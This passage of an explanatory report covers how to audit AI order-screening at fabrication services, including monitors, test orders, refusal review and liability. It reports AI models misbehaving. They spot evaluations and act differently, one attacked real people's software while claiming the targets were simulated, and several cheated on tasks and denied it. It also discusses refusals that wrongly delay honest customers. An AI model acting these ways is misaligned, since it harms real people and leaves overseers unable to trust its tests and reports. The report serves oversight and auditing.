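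Software could read every accepted order and flag some for human review. When AISI used an automated monitor to count cheating by models, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases identified by hand. It still treated the count as a lower bound. A service should likewise test its monitor on misses it has already confirmed, and the monitor should use a different model from the one that accepted the orders. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

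### Reviewing refusals

Reviewers who know that the service refused an order tend to look for reasons why it was right. So an auditor can mix refused and accepted orders, hide the decisions, and give reviewers only the information that was available when the service made its decision. Two reviewers should judge each order independently, because their rate of disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure false alarms.

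The reviewers also need a definition of a false alarm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, counts a block as a false alarm only if the classifiers were not intended to make it. It separately acknowledges that Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, so the classifiers will intentionally block some benign uses. A service should count both kinds of block, because they delay honest customers equally. Fixing mistaken holds requires a better model, but reducing intended holds on honest customers may require a different policy.

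A fall in refusals is weak evidence of improvement, because a model that had only become more lenient would also refuse less. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally strong. The drop alone can't confirm Anthropic's view.

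To check for unfairness, the auditor can apply the paired-order method to old orders, changing only one detail, such as the customer's surname. Models can give different answers to identical orders, so the auditor should run each version several times and compare how often the model holds each one. If the model holds 12% of orders under one set of names and 5% under another, the service has a problem that the auditor could not have found by reading individual files.

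A review of refusals can't show what a refused customer would have done with the parts. It also misses honest customers who saw the questionnaire and went elsewhere instead of ordering.

### How many test orders are enough?

Authorised testers can avoid that difficulty by placing test orders to check the screening, because they know the right response. Test orders can cover the whole process, from the upload page to the packing bench. Researchers have already tested DNA suppliers this way.

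If the true miss rate is *m*, and the service handles each of *n* test orders independently, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 1%, 300 test orders would all get the right response only 4.9% of the time. A perfect result on 300 tests therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after a perfect result is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Even a few misses raise the number considerably:

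| Misses found | Tests needed to support a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The auditor should fix the number of tests and the pass mark beforehand, since a service that keeps retesting will eventually get a good run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the related complaint that readers can't tell what score on Anthropic's biological risk tests would have crossed the company's threshold.

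Small shops can't place 3,000 test orders, which might outnumber their real ones. Ten shops that use the same screening software could pool 30 tests each, and catching all 300 would support the claim that their average miss rate is below 1%. But 30 tests at one shop can support only the claim that its own rate is below about 10%, and its staff may handle held orders much worse than staff at the other shops do.

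The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real attempts. Suppose all 300 tests use catalogued weapon parts, while 60% of real attempts involve ordinary brackets and a false explanation. The service could pass every test and still miss more than half of the real attempts. Similarly, 300 orders that are variations on ten basic stories may be little better than ten tests, which would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 26%.

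Test orders need to vary, and some need to come from an invented customer with an account history and a plausible website. Testers also need authorisation, because without it they may commit an offence by giving a false end-use statement or obtaining a restricted part. They can use harmless or invented designs. Someone at the service who takes no part in screening should know about the tests, so that the factory can stop a job before it makes or ships anything restricted.

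### When the model thinks it is being tested

A model may screen a test order more carefully than a real one if it recognises the test. AISI's report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes a pre-release test where, in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

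A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. The judge found such influence in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but acknowledged that the model's suspicion of tests makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

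In the worst case, the model catches every test it recognises, and those tests provide no evidence about real orders. If it recognised 43% of 300 tests, the remaining 171 would support a miss rate below about 1.7% instead of 1%. If it recognised 96%, only 12 useful tests would remain, enough to support a miss rate below about 22%. The 43% and 96% recognition rates do not come from fabrication orders, so these figures illustrate the size of the problem and are not estimates for any service.

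Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. A wrong description of the purpose shifted the model's results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

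A service can't avoid the problem by choosing another developer's model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. But the service can measure the effect by comparing how the model handles test orders and real orders with the same red flags. If the model holds 95% of test orders that combine a vague end use with a freight forwarder, but only 60% of matching real ones, the tests overstate how often it catches such orders. The auditor should also spread the tests over the year, since a burst of suspicious orders from new accounts would alert both the staff and the model.

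### Who should do the checking?

| Method | Who judges | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The service | Cheap enough for any shop | Often nobody checks until something goes wrong |
| Third-party certification | An accredited assessor | An outsider examines the records and runs tests | The service usually chooses and pays the assessor |
| Regulator-observed exercise | Officials who place test orders or watch others do so | Legal authority to use realistic orders | Depends on public money, so it may be rare |

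Under the 2024 American framework for gene synthesis, suppliers declared their own compliance. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this left dangerous gaps. Weathers recommends that the government accredit private assessors to audit suppliers' procedures. A federal agency would also authorise private testers to place orders containing sequences of concern. The assessments would start with audits of sequence and customer screening, and later include simulated attempts to deceive staff or split an order. A common scoring scheme would standardise how suppliers and screening tools identify sequences of concern.

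Weathers expects competition among assessors to make them more rigorous and cites financial services as a model. The main objection also comes from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Assessors who depend on suppliers for business could face similar pressure to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors itself, or by repeating a few of their tests and withdrawing accreditation from assessors whose results it can't reproduce.

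Export-compliance audits, such as the outside audits required by the 3D Systems settlement, have mostly examined past transactions. They can establish whether drawings went abroad without a licence, which test orders might never reveal. But records alone can't show how the service would respond to a customer with a well-prepared false story. A thorough certification would therefore include both record audits and test orders. It would lapse when the service replaced its screening model, since the old results may not apply to the new one.

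### Can a stated reason be trusted?

A model that refuses an order can always produce a reason, but the reason may not explain the decision. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often justified its actions by concluding, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results.

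Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the model says it refused the valve bodies because they were going to a freight forwarder. The auditor reruns the order with the fertiliser plant's own address. If the model still refuses, the forwarder can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove the stated reason false, because the vague end use might have been enough for a refusal. The auditor can then change facts that the model didn't mention. If a different surname reverses the decision, the stated reason left out something important.

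These tests show which facts affect the decision, which matters most for fairness, but they are too slow to run on every order. For routine decisions, the service should require each reason to cite a policy clause and a piece of evidence in the record. A reviewer can then decide whether the refusal was justified, regardless of how the system reached it.

### Appeals

A customer who thinks a refusal is wrong should be able to appeal to a person who took no part in the decision and can release the order if the law allows it. The reviewer should look at the customer's new evidence as well as the original file. If the model that refused the order also drafts the answer to the appeal, it may repeat its first mistake.

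A deadline of one or two working days would keep appeals useful for held orders. If the reviewer needs longer, the service should tell the customer which fact is still missing. When an appeal succeeds, the service should also look for other customers affected by the same error, most of whom won't have complained.

The reversal rate on appeal is hard to interpret because only some refused customers appeal. If a service refuses 1,000 orders, and 40 of the 50 appeals succeed, it has confirmed 40 false alarms but knows little about the 950 refusals that nobody appealed. The appealed cases may also be unrepresentative, since large companies with compliance staff are more likely to appeal than a start-up that can try another shop.

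### Reports to the authorities and voluntary disclosure

Reporting a suspicious customer is different from disclosing the service's own violation. American law doesn't generally require a machine shop to report suspicious orders, but there are exceptions. For example, the ITAR requires anyone who knows of a proposed or actual transfer of controlled military goods or data to certain prohibited countries, including China, to inform the State Department immediately. In other cases, a service can report its concerns to BIS, whose guidance gives a contact at its enforcement office. Any report should separate what the customer did from what the model inferred, and the service shouldn't warn the customer about the report.

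If an audit shows that the company itself broke export rules, the company can usually reduce its penalty by disclosing the violation. Commerce gives full credit only if the company reports the violation before the government has learned of it from another source and begun to investigate. After a first notice, the company normally has 180 days to send Commerce a full account, while the State Department allows 60 days. Since 2024, Commerce has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

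An automated service could easily disclose a violation too late. The customer who warned Quickparts in 2015 had already informed the government. A similar message could sit unread in an AI agent's log while the company loses its chance to disclose first. Software also repeats its mistakes, so if one drawing is misrouted, hundreds of others may have been too. Commerce recommends that companies review the previous five years before making a full disclosure, which is much easier if they have recorded the model and policy version for every order.

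### Who is liable when the AI accepts a bad order?

The service is most likely to be liable, since the US Commerce Department can penalise even unintended export violations. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a small consumer claim, but a manufacturer would probably find it just as hard to blame its ordering software.

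Other parties may share the liability. A customer who lied about the end use, or an employee who knowingly overrode a valid hold, may have committed an offence. The model's developer is harder to pursue, because its contract with the service will often limit its liability. New EU product-liability rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product, so an injured person might have a claim against a developer. It is unclear whether a court would find a screening model defective for missing one order.

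Criminal liability usually depends on intent, and a model's output is poor evidence of what a manager intended. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people can't scrutinise undermines accountability. Decision records help by showing what the managers knew and when.

A company may be reluctant to audit its decisions. If an audit finds unresolved red flags on 2% of accepted orders and the managers do nothing, the report becomes evidence against them. Avoiding audits for that reason is also risky, because regulators could see it as deliberate ignorance. The safest response is to decide before the audit who will correct the problems, by when, and what authority they will have to stop production.

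### How much to publish

Honest customers need to know what a service won't make, which documents it will ask for and how to appeal. Researchers need enough detail to find unfair rules. But a dishonest customer could use the same information to prepare a more convincing cover story.

For gene synthesis, Weathers suggests keeping the full database of dangerous sequences closed but publishing a selected part so that developers can train and check their software. A fabrication service could likewise publish its general policy, its error rates and some worked examples, and show the exact thresholds and remaining test cases only to auditors.

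Secrecy protects some rules much more than others. If a service holds orders whose stated end use contains the word "industrial", customers who learn of the rule will choose another word. A rule that a chemical plant must confirm an order for valve bodies works even when it is public, because the buyer still needs the plant's cooperation. BIS publishes its red flags, and companies still find them useful. Before keeping a rule secret, a service should ask whether better evidence would make the secrecy unnecessary.
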